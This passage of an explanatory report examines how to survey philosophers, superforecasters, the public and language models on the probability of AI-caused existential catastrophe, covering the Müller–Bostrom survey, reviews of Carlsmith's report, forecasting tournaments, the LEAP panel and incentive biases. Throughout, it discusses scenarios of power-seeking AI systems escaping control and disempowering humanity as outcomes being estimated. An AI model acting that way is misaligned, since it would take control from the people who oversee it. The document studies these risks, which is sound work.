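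But survey respondents have to give a probability, and finding a flaw in an argument doesn't provide one. A claim may be true even if every published defence of it fails, and experiments on AI systems may support it where arguments couldn't. If Thorstad's paper is right, it is a reason not to be confident of the claim, but not a reason to put the probability near zero.

Philosophers can also find other ways to divide up the question. In *AI Survival Stories*, Cappelen and Goldstein start from the premises that AI systems will keep improving until they are extremely powerful and that extremely powerful AI systems will destroy humanity. They then list "survival stories", the most likely ways for humanity to survive, and use them to make rough estimates of the probability of doom. *Estimating the probability of AI existential catastrophe* (2025), a commentary in the same journal, praises the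 method but warns that it may overestimate the risk by overlooking some stories, such as those with many superhuman AI systems instead of one.

Leaving out a way to survive could make the estimated risk much too high. Suppose humanity has three ways to survive, and each has a 50% chance of failing if the ones before it have failed. The probability of doom is then 12.5%, and a fourth way with the same odds would halve it. Carlsmith's premises have the opposite weakness, since any route to catastrophe he left out makes his figure too low. Giving each list to a random half of the respondents would show how much the choice of list changes their estimates.

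Moral philosophers are the natural people to ask what counts as an existential catastrophe, since knowing how neural networks work won't help answer that question. Two philosophers raised it in their comments on Carlsmith's draft, which he collected in *Reviews of “Is power-seeking AI an existential risk?”*. Christian Tarsney found it plausible that, in scenarios where AI systems take power, humans should have given it to them anyway. Ben Levinstein wanted more attention to the possibility that people will hand over power voluntarily. Two respondents who expect the same events could give very different probabilities if only one of them counts such outcomes as catastrophes.

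That knowledge matters for other premises, though, and philosophers usually lack it. David Wallace, another philosopher among the reviewers, doubted that anyone would teach AI systems their goals through anything as crude as training data. He may be right about the systems Carlsmith had in mind, but a machine learning researcher is better placed to judge. Philosophers also get little practice in forecasting. Referees judge their papers by the arguments, and a philosopher can have a long career without making a prediction that could turn out false.

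### Which philosophers

Philosophers of AI write about machine minds, agency and ethics, and many have encountered the arguments about extinction. Some are hostile to the whole subject, so a survey of this group would probably find more disagreement than one of safety researchers.

Philosophers who work in existential-risk research have studied the arguments most closely, but many chose the work because they were already worried. Bensinger's 2021 survey of safety researchers probably included some of them. *Predict responses to the “existential risk from AI” survey* lists the Future of Humanity Institute, which employed many philosophers, among the organisations he contacted.

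Most philosophers work on something other than AI, such as Kant or the theory of knowledge. They didn't choose their jobs because of AI, so selection into the field affects them least, but many have never examined the arguments about AI risk. A Kant scholar can still spot a bad inference, though only after reading the argument, which a one-line survey question doesn't include.

### The survey of 2012–13

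Müller and Bostrom, both at the Future of Humanity Institute, sent one short questionnaire to four groups. The first two were people who had attended a 2011 conference in Thessaloniki on the philosophy and theory of AI, and people at two Oxford conferences on artificial general intelligence in December 2012. The other two were members of the Greek Association for Artificial Intelligence, who were all published researchers, and the 100 most-cited living authors in AI.

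Respondents had to assume that "high-level machine intelligence" would exist at some point. Müller and Bostrom defined it as a machine that can carry out most human professions at least as well as a typical human, a less demanding definition than ESPAI later used for the same term. Respondents then divided 100% among five long-run effects on humanity, from "extremely good" to "extremely bad (existential catastrophe)". The last column of the table gives the median year by which each group thought there was a 50% chance that such machines would exist.

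| Group | Invited | Replied | Response rate | Mean for "extremely bad" | 50% chance of the machines |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Philosophy and theory of AI conference | 88 | 43 | 49% | 18% | 2048 |
| Artificial general intelligence conferences | 111 | 72 | 65% | 24% | 2040 |
| Greek AI association | about 250 | 26 | 10% | 6% | 2050 |
| 100 most-cited AI authors | 100 | 29 | 29% | 8% | 2050 |
| All | 549 | 170 | 31% | 18% | 2040 |

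The probabilities are means, so readers shouldn't compare them with ESPAI's medians.

Only 20 of the 170 respondents gave philosophy as their main discipline, against 107 for computer science, so philosophers made up fewer than half of the 43 respondents from the philosophy conference. The results therefore don't show that philosophers were more than twice as worried as technical researchers.

The conference's mean of 18% is therefore almost no evidence of what the philosophers thought. The 20 philosophers could have averaged anywhere from 0%, if the other 23 respondents averaged 34%, to 39%, if the others all answered 0%. The individual answers would show the philosophers' actual average, and Müller and Bostrom promised to put them online. But the results page on the conference's website, PT-AI's *ai polls*, now contains only a reference to their article.

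The conference's figures are still useful evidence about people who approach AI theoretically, whatever their discipline. Müller and Bostrom say that most of these respondents don't do technical work and that they are often critical of claims that progress will be easy. The respondents expected advanced AI at about the same time as the Greek researchers and the most-cited authors did, but thought catastrophe two to three times as likely. If that difference is real, it concerns what advanced AI would do rather than when it will arrive.

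The 10-point gap between the conference participants and the most-cited authors may not be real. Müller and Bostrom give no measure of spread for this question, but if the standard deviation was 25 points, the gap has a margin of error of about 12 points.

Hubert Dreyfus, a prominent philosopher who had criticised AI research since the 1960s and gave a keynote at the Thessaloniki conference, refused to take part, calling the questionnaire biased and a waste of time. He wrote that talk of imminent superintelligence "shows no understanding of the failure of all work in AI". Someone with that opinion would probably have given catastrophe a low probability, so refusals like his may have raised the group's mean.

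Müller and Bostrom wrote personally to 11 people from the conference who hadn't replied and got one more answer. They compared that person's expected dates with the rest of the group's but did not report the person's probability of catastrophe.

### Four philosophers on Carlsmith's premises

The reviews of Carlsmith's report show more about why philosophers disagree, because most reviewers put probabilities on the same six premises. Open Philanthropy asked for the reviews, and Carlsmith published those whose writers agreed to publication, which an academic economist declined. The table leaves out some superforecasters whose reviews Carlsmith added later. The overall figures are the reviewers' own, so they needn't equal the product of the premises' probabilities. A dash marks a premise without a usable separate estimate.

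| Reviewer | Feasibility | Incentives | Alignment difficulty | Damage | Disempowerment | Value | Overall |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Levinstein (philosopher) | 75% | 65% | 65% | 80% | 50% | 90% | 12% |
| Tarsney (philosopher) | 55% | 80% | 50% | 40% | 50% | 80% | 3.5% |
| Wallace (philosopher) | 10% | 80% | 30% | 95% | 75% | – | 2% |
| Thorstad (philosopher) | 75% | 20% | 0.1% | 30% | 0.5% | 98% | 0.00002% |
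| Soares | 85% | – | – | – | – | – | over 77% |
| Kokotajlo | 77% | 90% | 75% | 90% | 95% | 98% | 65% |
| Lifland | 65% | 90% | 75% | 90% | 80% | 95% | 30% |
| Nanda | 65% | 50% | 70% | 63% | 64% | 98% | 9% |
| Anonymous software engineer | 90% | 50% | 80% | 10% | 90% | 70% | 2% |
| Aschenbrenner | 25% | 80% | 40% | 65% | 20% | 50% | 0.5% |
| Garfinkel | 30% | 80% | 15% | 50% | 30% | 75% | 0.4% |
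| Anonymous computer scientist | – | 50% | – | over 80% | far below 1% | – | under 0.001% |

Thorstad's estimate is about one in five million, and Levinstein's is 600,000 times that. Among the other three philosophers, the highest estimate is only six times the lowest. The estimates of the eight reviewers who aren't philosophers also vary widely, from less than 0.001% to more than 77%. The philosophers' median is just under 3% and the others' is 5.5%, but with so few people, this is no evidence of a difference between professions.

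The sixfold gap between Levinstein and Wallace comes almost entirely from feasibility. Wallace didn't rate the value premise, so the fair comparison is between their first five premises. Replacing Wallace's 10% for feasibility with Levinstein's 75% raises the product of Wallace's five figures to 12.8%, close to Levinstein's 12.7%. The two philosophers therefore differ mainly on how soon engineers can build the systems, a technical question on which neither has special expertise. The dates of the reviews may explain part of the gap, because Wallace's was public by October 2022, while Carlsmith added Levinstein's in July 2023, after the release of ChatGPT.

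Thorstad's estimate is so low because of his figures for alignment difficulty and disempowerment. If he had used Carlsmith's 40% for each, his estimate would be 0.7%. In his review he asked for a more positive argument for instrumental convergence and doubted that humanity would lose power permanently. A philosopher is well placed to raise both objections. But putting alignment difficulty at 0.1% means being 99.9% sure that safe systems will not be much harder to build than dangerous ones that look attractive. Doubts about one argument can't justify that much confidence without separate evidence that building safe systems will be easy.

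Philosophers have their best claim to expertise on the value premise. The three who rated it gave it between 80% and 98%, while the other usable answers ranged from 50% to 98%. The philosophers agreed more closely on this premise than on any other, but it affects the final estimate least, since even an answer of 50% would only halve that estimate.

None of this shows what a typical philosopher thinks, since Open Philanthropy didn't pick its reviewers at random. Who counts as a philosopher is also unclear. Carlsmith has a doctorate in philosophy, and Kokotajlo was a doctoral student in it before he turned to AI. Counting Kokotajlo as a philosopher would raise the group's highest estimate from 12% to 65%.

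### Order and wording

Training in argument may not make philosophers less sensitive to how a survey presents its questions. In *Expertise in Moral Reasoning* (2012), the philosopher Eric Schwitzgebel and the psychologist Fiery Cushman found that the order of moral dilemmas affected philosophers' answers about as much as other people's. For the 2015 study, they recruited 497 people with graduate degrees in philosophy and 921 with graduate degrees in other subjects, and tried to eliminate the effect.

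Respondents read about a runaway boxcar that would kill five people. In one case, somebody could switch it to a side track, where it would kill one person. In another, somebody could stop it by pushing a man into its path. Of the respondents who saw the switch first, 24% rated the two actions as morally equal, compared with 45% of those who saw the push first. The order also affected the ratings of respondents who got a version with a trapdoor instead of a push.

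Wording had an even larger effect. Respondents chose between a programme that would save a fixed number of people from a disaster and a gamble that might save everyone or no one. Among philosophers, 32% chose the gamble when the options described how many would be saved, and 79% when the same options described how many would die. The figures for the other academics were 43% and 83%.

Schwitzgebel and Cushman told half of the respondents to consider other ways of describing each case, and made them wait 15 seconds before answering. The effects were no smaller for these respondents, or for those who were familiar with the dilemmas, had a stable prior opinion or called themselves experts. Among professors who specialised in ethics, the share who rated the two actions as equal was 26% when the switch came first and 56% when it came second. This shift was larger than among the other philosophers,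 though the difference could be due to chance.

Philosophers' general principles may be steadier than their verdicts on cases. In 2012, changing the order of the cases lowered from 62% to 46% the share who accepted one well-known principle, that killing someone as a means is worse than killing them as a side effect. In 2015 the shares were 59% and 62%, too close to count as a difference. But Daily Nous' *Intuitive Expertise in Moral Judgments*, a guest post on a philosophy news site, reports that later work has confirmed the main result.

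These experiments tested moral judgements. Schwitzgebel and Cushman leave open whether the same effects extend to other philosophical questions, and estimating whether AI systems will escape control is even less like what they tested. The results apply most directly to judging what counts as a catastrophe. A philosopher who has just read about AI systems killing everyone may judge a peaceful handover of power more leniently than one who reads about the handover first. Philosophers were no more easily swayed than other academics, so these effects are no reason to exclude them, but an organiser should randomise the order of questions for them as for anyone else.

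### Polls of the profession

Nobody appears to have polled the philosophy profession on the probability that AI will cause human extinction. The obvious place to look is the PhilPapers Survey, which Bourget and Chalmers ran in 2009 with 30 questions and in 2020 with 100. *The 2020 PhilPapers Survey* reports that the second round reached 1,785 philosophers. The full list in PhilPapers' *Survey questions* includes free will, time travel and whether to eat meat, but nothing on extinction or the risks of AI.

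In the survey question closest to AI extinction risk, philosophers said which groups have some conscious members. According to a blog post, *what philosophers believe 2020 edition* (2021), 3% included current AI systems and 39% included future ones. These answers don't measure concern about extinction, because a system could take power without being conscious. They matter more for the value premise, since someone who thinks AI systems can have experiences has more reason to think that a future without humans could still be good.

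Bourget and Chalmers considered asking whether human-level AI is possible, but the survey's discussion document (PhilPapers, 2020) shows that they left the question out. The document lists most of the other questions that they considered or that people suggested, and AI extinction isn't among them.

Émile Torres, a philosopher who writes about human extinction, wrote a survey of roughly 50 questions on the subject. *What Do Philosophers Think About Human Extinction?* in Daily Nous invited both students and professors to take it. Torres mainly wanted to know whether respondents thought extinction would be good or bad, and whether it would be wrong to cause or allow it, so the answers couldn't be used to estimate the probability of extinction by AI.

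The replies to the invitation suggest how philosophers might react to such a question. One person asked whether "a world without humanity would be good" meant good in itself or better than a world with people in it. Another said that many of the questions were badly phrased, and that they had answered "neither agree nor disagree" to many, partly because the questions required predictions nobody is qualified to make. Torres replied that many philosophers had reviewed the survey beforehand and none had complained. Müller and Bostrom had a similar experience. Their respondents commented more often on the difficulty of writing good questions than on the difficulty of prediction, and one expert objected that they couldn't say what a "typical human" is.

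Reaching the profession would be fairly easy, because PhilPapers had a target list of about 7,800 philosophers in 2020. But if a poll asked them only for a probability, many would probably refuse to answer and many others would guess about technical matters. A survey would make better use of their training if it gave them a two-page statement of the argument and asked which premise has the weakest support. It could also ask which of several described futures they would call an existential catastrophe.

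The answers would still be opinions. Bourget and Chalmers don't claim their own surveys are a guide to the truth, because it isn't clear that philosophers' views tend to converge on it. But if most philosophers picked the same premise as the weakest, researchers would know where to look for better evidence.

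## Surveying trained forecasters and the public

An organiser could choose respondents for the accuracy of their past forecasts, regardless of what they know about AI. Superforecasters are the obvious candidates. Burgman and colleagues' results support this approach, since they found that reputation was a poor guide to accuracy and recommended testing people instead. Superforecasters also didn't take up forecasting because of AI, so selection into the field should affect their answers less than it affects those of safety researchers.

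Forecasters' records come from tournaments. The organisers ask, for example, whether a country will enter a recession within a year, then wait and score each forecast. A common score is the squared difference between the forecast and the outcome, which counts as 1 if the event happens and 0 if it doesn't, so lower is better. If the event happens, a forecast of 80% scores (1 − 0.8)² = 0.04 and a forecast of 30% scores 0.49. *The Reasoning Under Uncertainty Trap* (2024) notes that only about 1.5% of the volunteers who take part become superforecasters. On a similar scoring rule, the superforecasters' combined forecasts scored 0.146 and the other participants' scored 0.195.

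That advantage was measured on questions that specialists had worded carefully and that soon had a clear answer. Karger, Atanasov and Tetlock (2022) warned in *Improving Judgments of Existential Risk* that forecasting tournaments are poorly suited to questions about extinction, because feedback on accuracy comes too slowly and it is hard to find earlier events that would show who is right about extinction.

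### The 2022 tournament

The Forecasting Research Institute ran its Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament between June and October 2022. Bridget Williams, writing with the institute, reports that 89 superforecasters and 80 experts took part. The experts came from universities, research laboratories and think tanks. Only some of them worked on AI, and the others specialised in different threats, such as pandemics or nuclear weapons.

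Participants first made forecasts alone. The organisers then grouped superforecasters with superforecasters and experts with experts, before mixing the two. Finally, teams read another team's reasoning and could revise their forecasts again. There were 59 questions, according to *The Returns to Science in the Presence of Technological Risk* (2023), with prizes for accuracy on those due in 2024 and 2030.

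No organiser can pay a prize for a correct forecast of extinction in 2100, so for long-range questions the institute asked participants to predict each other's forecasts and rewarded the closest predictions. This encourages people to think carefully about what others believe, but it makes forecasts more accurate only if the others are roughly right. The institute also rewarded persuasive explanations to encourage participants to share their best arguments.

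The table gives the median forecasts for 2100. The first two rows come from *Announcing “Forecasting Existential Risks”* and include every cause.

| Outcome by 2100 | Superforecasters | Experts |
|---|---|---|
| More than 10% of humanity dies within five years | 9% | 20% |
| Human extinction | 1% | 6% |
| Human extinction caused by AI | 0.38% | 3% (AI experts) |

In the tournament, the experts' median estimate of AI extinction risk was about eight times the superforecasters'. Both were lower than the 5% that published AI researchers gave in the 2022 ESPAI, but the tournament's outcome was also much narrower. It defined extinction as a world population below 5,000, according to Astral Codex Ten's *The Extinction Tournament*. If AI systems took control permanently and left a million people alive, that would count under ESPAI's definition but not the tournament's. Alexander, who wrote the post,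 put the chance of extinction by AI at 33%, so he found the tournament's figures low even for this narrower outcome.

Four months of discussion hardly changed either side's forecasts. Karger, Rosenberg and colleagues (2025), in *Subjective-probability forecasts of existential risk*, say this would be puzzling if participants had weighed each other's evidence methodically. They suspect that people looked for evidence that confirmed their views, and did so more freely on distant questions because they would never face the embarrassment of being proved wrong. In support, they report that the strongest believers in AI risk made extreme forecasts for the long run but not for the short run, and overestimated other participants' long-run forecasts.

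The evidence for this explanation is suggestive at best. Someone who thinks AI will become dangerous only once it is far more capable should make ordinary forecasts for 2024 and alarming ones for 2100. Someone can also overestimate other people's worry and still be right about AI. And two groups can both reason well and still disagree if they start from different assumptions and the evidence they exchange is consistent with both.

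### How the short-term forecasts turned out

By mid-2025, 38 of the tournament's questions had answers, and the institute scored them. *Assessing Near-Term Accuracy in the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament* reports that superforecasters and experts were about equally accurate overall, and much more accurate than educated members of the public. The superforecasters and experts both expected too much progress in climate technology and too little in AI.

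Superforecasters underestimated AI progress the most. The Forecasting Research Institute's *What did forecasters get right and wrong* reports that language models scored much higher than participants had expected on MATH (competition mathematics), MMLU (multiple-choice questions from many academic subjects) and QuALITY (reading comprehension of long texts). These errors are probably closer to one mistake than to three, because anyone who underestimated how fast language models would improve would have forecast too low on all three tests.

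The overall tie weakens the case for choosing respondents by their forecasting record. Superforecasters had earned their title by being more accurate than others, yet overall they did no better than people the institute had chosen for their knowledge, and on AI they did worse. The tie also gives no reason to prefer either group's estimate of extinction risk. However, the comparison used only 38 questions on very different subjects, so it could have missed a modest difference in skill.

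In Carlsmith's terms, the mistakes about AI mainly concern feasibility, and correcting them might not change the extinction estimate much. Suppose superforecasters gave feasibility by 2100 a 50% chance in 2022 and now consider it certain. Their extinction estimate would double from 0.38% to 0.76%, still a quarter of the AI experts' 3%. This correction would close the whole gap only if their original feasibility estimate had been below 13%. Most of the gap therefore probably comes from other premises, unless faster progress also makes people much less able to keep control of AI.

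### Two months of debate

In April and May 2023 the Forecasting Research Institute brought together 22 people who disagreed strongly about AI. The eleven sceptics were nine superforecasters and two experts, and the eleven concerned participants were all experts. In the institute's *Results from an Adversarial Collaboration on AI Risk*, the concerned group put the probability of an AI-caused existential catastrophe by 2100 at 20%, and the sceptics put it at 0.12%. The groups spent weeks reading, arguing and looking for the source of their disagreement, but their views barely moved closer together.

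Field's respondents read one short passage, but these sceptics had weeks with people who knew the arguments well and still put the risk at about one in 800. This counts against the idea that sceptics simply lack information. However, the institute had recruited people with firm opinions, who are probably the hardest to persuade. An engineer who has never thought about the subject might change their mind more easily.

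Participants also looked for questions about the next few years whose answers would narrow their disagreement. By their own estimates, the best one would close about 5% of the gap, or one percentage point. In a related project, the institute interviewed 21 AI experts and three superforecasters to find better short-term questions about extinction by AI. Eight superforecasters then judged how much each answer would change their minds. The new questions that resolve in 2030 were on average nine times as informative as popular AI questions on two forecasting platforms. Still, the debate suggests that even good questions may leave most of the disagreement in place.

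The two groups were much closer on a question about the next thousand years and a wider set of outcomes, which included a major fall in population or very low wellbeing. The concerned group gave 40% and the sceptics 30%. Many of the sceptics evidently thought AI could do terrible harm eventually. Because this question had both a later deadline and a broader outcome, the answers can't show whether the groups had disagreed mainly about how soon the harm would come or about how bad it would be.

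The definition may also have made the gap look larger. Short of extinction, an event counted as a catastrophe only if it kept either the world economy below $1 trillion a year or the population below one million for at least a million years. One reader objected that this covered only about a quarter of the AI takeovers he expected, because he saw no reason for the economy to collapse after a takeover. A sceptic who expected humanity to lose power but survive in large numbers could have answered 0.12% without contradiction.

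### The current panel

Unlike a one-off tournament, LEAP surveys the same people about AI roughly every month for three years. *The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel* (Murphy, Rosenberg and colleagues, 2025) describes a panel of 339 experts from industry, universities and policy, including AI scientists, company leaders and economists whom the institute invited for their standing in their fields. Superforecasters and members of the public answer many of the same questions as separate groups. A panel this broad covers more of Carlsmith's premises than a survey of AI researchers does, but its median depends on how many people from each profession the institute invites.

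Murphy and colleagues found that about half of the variation in the experts' forecasts came from disagreement between experts, and about half from each expert's uncertainty about their own answer. A published median does not show how large either source of variation is.

LEAP has also shown how easily the answers to an indirect question can be misread. An early survey described slow, moderate and rapid AI progress by 2030 and asked what share of the panel would later choose each description as the best match. The Forecasting Research Institute at first reported the answers as the probabilities of the three scenarios. But someone who was certain of moderate progress might still expect 20% of colleagues to choose "rapid". Readers of the institute's *Introducing LEAP* pointed out the error, and the institute corrected its report. Critics also complained that respondents couldn't answer "none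 of these".

The ninth survey, in May and June 2026, asked about an AI catastrophe. The Forecasting Research Institute's *Forecasting Major Risks from AI* defines this as AI directly causing the deaths, within a five-year period, of more than 10% of the people alive at its start. The experts estimated the probability of a catastrophe without assuming any particular rate of AI progress, and also under two scenarios. In the slow scenario, AI in 2030 is only a capable assistant to human workers. In the rapid scenario, it matches or beats the best humans at mental and physical tasks.

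| Median expert's estimate | By 2030 | By 2050 | By 2100 |
|---|---|---|---|
| If progress is slow | 0.08% | 1% | 2% |
| No assumption about progress | 0.3% | 2% | 5% |
| If progress is rapid | 1% | 5% | 10% |

The middle row, from the Forecasting Research Institute's *Automating Catastrophic Risk Forecasts* (2026), best summarizes what the panel believes. If AI killed everyone within a five-year period, that would count as a catastrophe here, so the panel's median for such an extinction by 2100 should be no higher than 5%. ESPAI's 10% median doesn't contradict this, because its question is broader and has no deadline.

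The other rows are useful to readers who disagree with the experts about progress, and there is some reason to disagree. The Forecasting Research Institute's *What Experts and Superforecasters Think About the Future of AI Research* concludes from recent test results that its median expert is substantially underestimating progress. A reader who expects the rapid scenario can use the panel's 5% for 2050 instead of its 2%. Optimists and pessimists on the panel agreed that fast progress leaves governments and society less time to adapt, but disagreed about whether smaller disasters would lead to protective rules before a larger one killed 10% of humanity.

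The institute's summary gives only the experts' medians for this catastrophe and doesn't divide the experts by profession. It does compare experts with superforecasters and the public on a much smaller harm, an AI-driven event that kills at least 50 people or costs $100 billion by the end of 2050. The median expert gave this a 62% chance, and the median superforecaster gave it 70%.

Superforecasters don't always give lower estimates of harm from AI. Their low 2022 estimate of extinction risk may reflect doubt that an AI disaster would kill almost everyone, more than doubt that AI would cause disasters. Experts and superforecasters have also come to similar views about when AGI will arrive. In the Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines*, the median years for AGI, assuming it arrives before 2100, are 2050 for experts and 2047 for superforecasters.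 To count as AGI, a system must outperform a professional in the top tenth of the field in every mainly non-physical occupation.

### Members of the public

The public gave the smaller harm a median probability of 35%, about half the superforecasters' figure. This doesn't fit the common picture of an anxious public and calm specialists, although the question was about any large accident, and one about extinction might produce a different order. The specialists may know more ways for software to cause a disaster. They most often expected one to start with a cyberattack or with errors that AI had introduced into critical infrastructure.

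The public's estimates provide little evidence about the risk itself. College graduates, mostly from Britain and the United States, answered some of the 2022 tournament's questions and were clearly less accurate than either group of participants on those that have since been resolved. Their extinction estimates also fell enormously when the organisers asked for odds of "1 in X" instead of a percentage.

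A public survey can still show how much risk people think they are facing, which a government needs to know before it asks them to accept that risk or pay to reduce it. For that purpose, asking which risks people would accept may be more useful than asking for probabilities. The sample should also represent the whole population, so it shouldn't be limited to college graduates.

### Language models as respondents

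In September 2026 the Forecasting Research Institute launched the Automated AI Risk Outlook (AIRO), a public dashboard of forecasts by language models. Every week, each model searches the web, reads sources and submits probabilities with a short explanation (*Automated AI Risk Outlook (AIRO)*, 2026). At launch, the dashboard showed the median of four models' forecasts.

The models' median probability of an AI catastrophe, defined much as in LEAP, was 0.47% by 2030, 6% by 2050 and 12.3% by 2100. The models' and experts' estimates are similar for the next few years, but the models' figure is three times the experts' for 2050 and more than double for 2100. The models' estimates for 2050 ranged from 1.5% (Opus 5) to 7.5% (GPT-6 Astra). Since the median was 6%, the other two estimates must both have been between 4.5% and 7.5%, so Opus 5's was well below the rest.

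The argument for surveying AI models, as for superforecasters, is their forecasting record. The Forecasting Research Institute says that a model matched superforecasters on its forecasting test in July 2026. The Straits Times' *Start-ups are betting on AI to predict the future* reports that AI models took the top two places in the Metaculus Cup, a forecasting competition, that September. Models can also answer hundreds of related questions without tiring, and an organiser can repeat the survey after any important event. But their records, like those of superforecasters, come from questions that resolved soon afterwards.

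Models are also less independent of one another than people are. All four on the dashboard came from two companies, OpenAI and Anthropic, and they may find the same published estimates when they search the web. A model can also repeat a published estimate without searching if the estimate was in its training data.

Julian Kauk found signs of this in *Large language models put existential risk from artificial intelligence at 10%*. He asked 241 models without web access ESPAI's general question, and their median answer was 10.0%. The middle 90% of the models' answers ran from 3.5% to 15.8%, which would look like a consensus to someone who surveyed only the models. Among the 1,321 researchers who had answered the same question in 2023, the middle 90% ran from 0% to 70%.

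Kauk thinks the models' answers probably reflect their training data, including published polls of experts, and the choices companies make when they train models to behave well. Surveys, experts, forecasters or similar sources appeared in 18% of the models' explanations. The answers can't just be repeating the 2023 survey, whose median was 5% and mean 16.2%, but they could be a rough average of everything people have written on the subject.

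More expensive models, which tend to be more capable, gave higher estimates, from about 7% for the cheapest to 13% for the most expensive. This result is harder to explain as models repeating human opinions. Kauk suggests that capable models' estimates may reflect information about their own abilities, but says his data can't show it. These models may also have absorbed more of what safety researchers have written. A company could test these explanations by training two otherwise similar models, one of them without any published estimates of the risk, and comparing their answers. Until someone does, adding 241 models to a survey would mostly count the same human opinions again.

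## How incentives could bias each group's answers

A respondent may know a lot about AI and still give a poor estimate because one answer suits them better than another. Philosophers have interests too, although one reader in the 2021 Astral Codex Ten thread thought this was less of a problem with them than with people who build AI. *How to recognize a trustworthy clinical practice guideline*, a guide to judging medical advice, counts professional status and intellectual commitments as possible conflicts of interest, alongside money. By that standard, every group that surveys invite has a conflict, and most have some interests that favor a higher estimate and others that favor a lower one.

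| Group | Reasons to give a lower estimate | Reasons to give a higher estimate |
|---|---|---|
| Company staff | Their shares could lose value if the danger alarms regulators, and a low estimate makes their work easier to defend | A dangerous product sounds like a powerful one, and safety teams may get more staff if the risk looks large |
| University AI researchers | Regulation could restrict their research, and talk of extinction may draw attention away from present harms | Warnings attract press coverage and grants for safety work |
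| AI safety researchers | They want colleagues and officials to take them seriously | Their funders assume that the risk is serious |
| Philosophers | A paper that exposes a weak argument helps a career | Some work for the organisations that fund research on the risk |
| Superforecasters | They want to look accurate, and if humanity survives, low estimates will look better | Organisers have more reason to hire them if the risk might be large |

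### How strong the accusations are

Critics accuse company staff of bias in both directions. Some expect people with shares in an AI company to play down the danger. Others dismissed the extinction warnings of September 2026 as advertising. Carissa Véliz, an Oxford philosopher, told The Irish Times that for some people such forecasts might be partly a marketing strategy (*If AI has a '10% chance' of killing us all by 2030*, 2026). If a critic blames shares for every low estimate and marketing for every high one, no answer could contradict the theory, so critics should say in advance which direction of bias they expect.

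Drake Thomas, who works at Anthropic, denied the marketing charge, writing that he would give up his shares in the company for a 1% better chance of everyone getting through this alive. Zeteo's *The AI Apocalypse?* (2026), which collected statements by AI company staff, asked whether he and his colleagues would do so once Anthropic's planned stock market listing brings in billions. Thomas may well mean it, but he gave up nothing by saying it. Mary Phuong of Google DeepMind encouraged people to be suspicious of her word because an AI lab pays her, according to SMARTmania's report on her interview with Palisade.

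Fear of regulation doesn't seem to be widespread among AI researchers. Sandle (2026), in *AI researchers sound alarm over self-improving systems and catastrophic risk*, reports a survey in which more than half of the researchers favoured slowing or stopping frontier AI development. This is weaker evidence about university researchers than it looks, because a limit on the largest models would mostly restrict companies.

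There is better evidence that some academics worry that talk of extinction draws attention away from present harms. Tim van Erven, a machine learning researcher in Amsterdam, took part in ESPAI and regretted it. He told Scientific American that people use vague talk of extinction as "a smokescreen" for more urgent problems. But someone who honestly considers extinction very unlikely would also resent the attention it gets, so we can't tell from his complaint whether concern about attention shaped his belief about extinction or the belief came first.

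The same difficulty arises with safety researchers. Many were worried about the risk before they were paid to work on it, so their funding may be a result of their opinions. It could still make those opinions harder to change, since a researcher who decided the risk was negligible might struggle to get another grant.

Some philosophers are less disinterested than the reader in 2021 supposed. Carlsmith, a philosopher by training, wrote his report while working at Open Philanthropy, which has also helped to fund AI Impacts. Kanter and Mankowitz (2026) studied a similar problem in medicine in *Prevalence of ties to industry-funded organizations among patient and consumer representatives*. They looked at the people who represent the public on drug advisory committees, some of whom are active in groups that drug companies support. But a connection with a funder doesn't determine the answer. Open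 Philanthropy also requested the reviews of Carlsmith's report, and in one of them Thorstad put the risk at about one in five million.

### What anonymity removes

An interest can distort an answer in at least three ways, and anonymity helps with only some of them.

*Deliberate misreporting* means giving a number one doesn't believe. An engineer who thinks the risk is 20% might say 2% because a manager could see the answer. Anonymity removes that reason, but it doesn't stop someone from exaggerating to influence the published result. It may even make exaggerating easier, because nobody can ask them to defend the number. Reporting medians limits the damage, since a few inflated answers barely move them.

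*Motivated belief* means coming to believe what is convenient. Véliz calls predictions "wishful", because what people want influences what they expect. Neel Nanda of Google DeepMind told Palisade that he would leave if he didn't believe his work directly reduced the risks. He may be right about his work, but anyone who wants to keep such a job has a reason to believe that it reduces the risks. Anonymity doesn't reduce this bias, because the respondent is already giving an honest opinion.

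*Social pressure* means moving an answer towards what others would approve of. Anonymity removes the fear of being identified, but respondents may still not want to seem foolish, even to themselves. The 2020 survey of safety researchers was anonymous, yet one respondent felt uneasy about giving a much higher answer than his colleagues.

### The size of such effects in medicine

Researchers have measured the influence of money much more thoroughly in medicine than in AI. The closest parallel to a survey of experts is *Conflicts of interest and recommendations in clinical guidelines, advisory committee reports* (Nejstgaard, Bero and colleagues, 2020), which combines studies of medical recommendations. Favourable recommendations were 1.26 times as common when the experts had financial conflicts of interest, with a 95% confidence interval of 1.09 to 1.44. For opinion pieces alone the ratio was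 2.62, but the interval ran from 0.91 to 7.55, so there may be no effect. Most of the studies compared documents that could also differ in other ways, such as the drug they discussed.

There is less evidence on professional interests. Nejstgaard and colleagues found that, among 12 breast cancer guidelines, those with radiologists as authors recommended routine screening about twice as often as the others, but the researchers could not rule out chance. Radiologists carry out the screening, much as safety researchers would do the extra safety work if governments took AI extinction risk more seriously.

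Individual votes are even closer to survey answers. Expert committees advise the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) on whether to approve new drugs, and *Revisiting financial conflicts of interest in FDA advisory committees* (2014) analyses 15,739 votes by their members. Members with financial ties only to the company seeking approval were more likely to vote in its favour, with an odds ratio of 1.49. If members without ties voted for the company 70% of the time, members with these ties would do so about 78% of the time. For members who sat on advisory boards only for that company, the odds ratio was 4.97, which would mean about 92%.

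Members with ties to both the company and its competitors voted much like members with no ties. A drug company may gain when a competitor's drug fails, so those two interests can cancel out. Ties to several AI companies are less likely to cancel out, because all of the companies could suffer if the public decided that advanced AI was too dangerous to build. An engineer with shares in three of them would have more reason to hope that the risk is small than an engineer with shares in only one.

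Gentilini, Raymakers and Rand's review of 18 studies on the same committees, *Conflicts of Interest in United States Food and Drug Administration Advisory Committees*, found only mixed evidence that conflicts affect members' votes. It found much more consistent evidence that members of the public who spoke at the meetings were more likely to support the drug if they had financial conflicts, with odds ratios between 3.0 and 6.1. This may be partly because people who already like a drug are keener to speak for it. If so, the public statements of AI company staff deserve more suspicion than the answers of a random sample of their colleagues.

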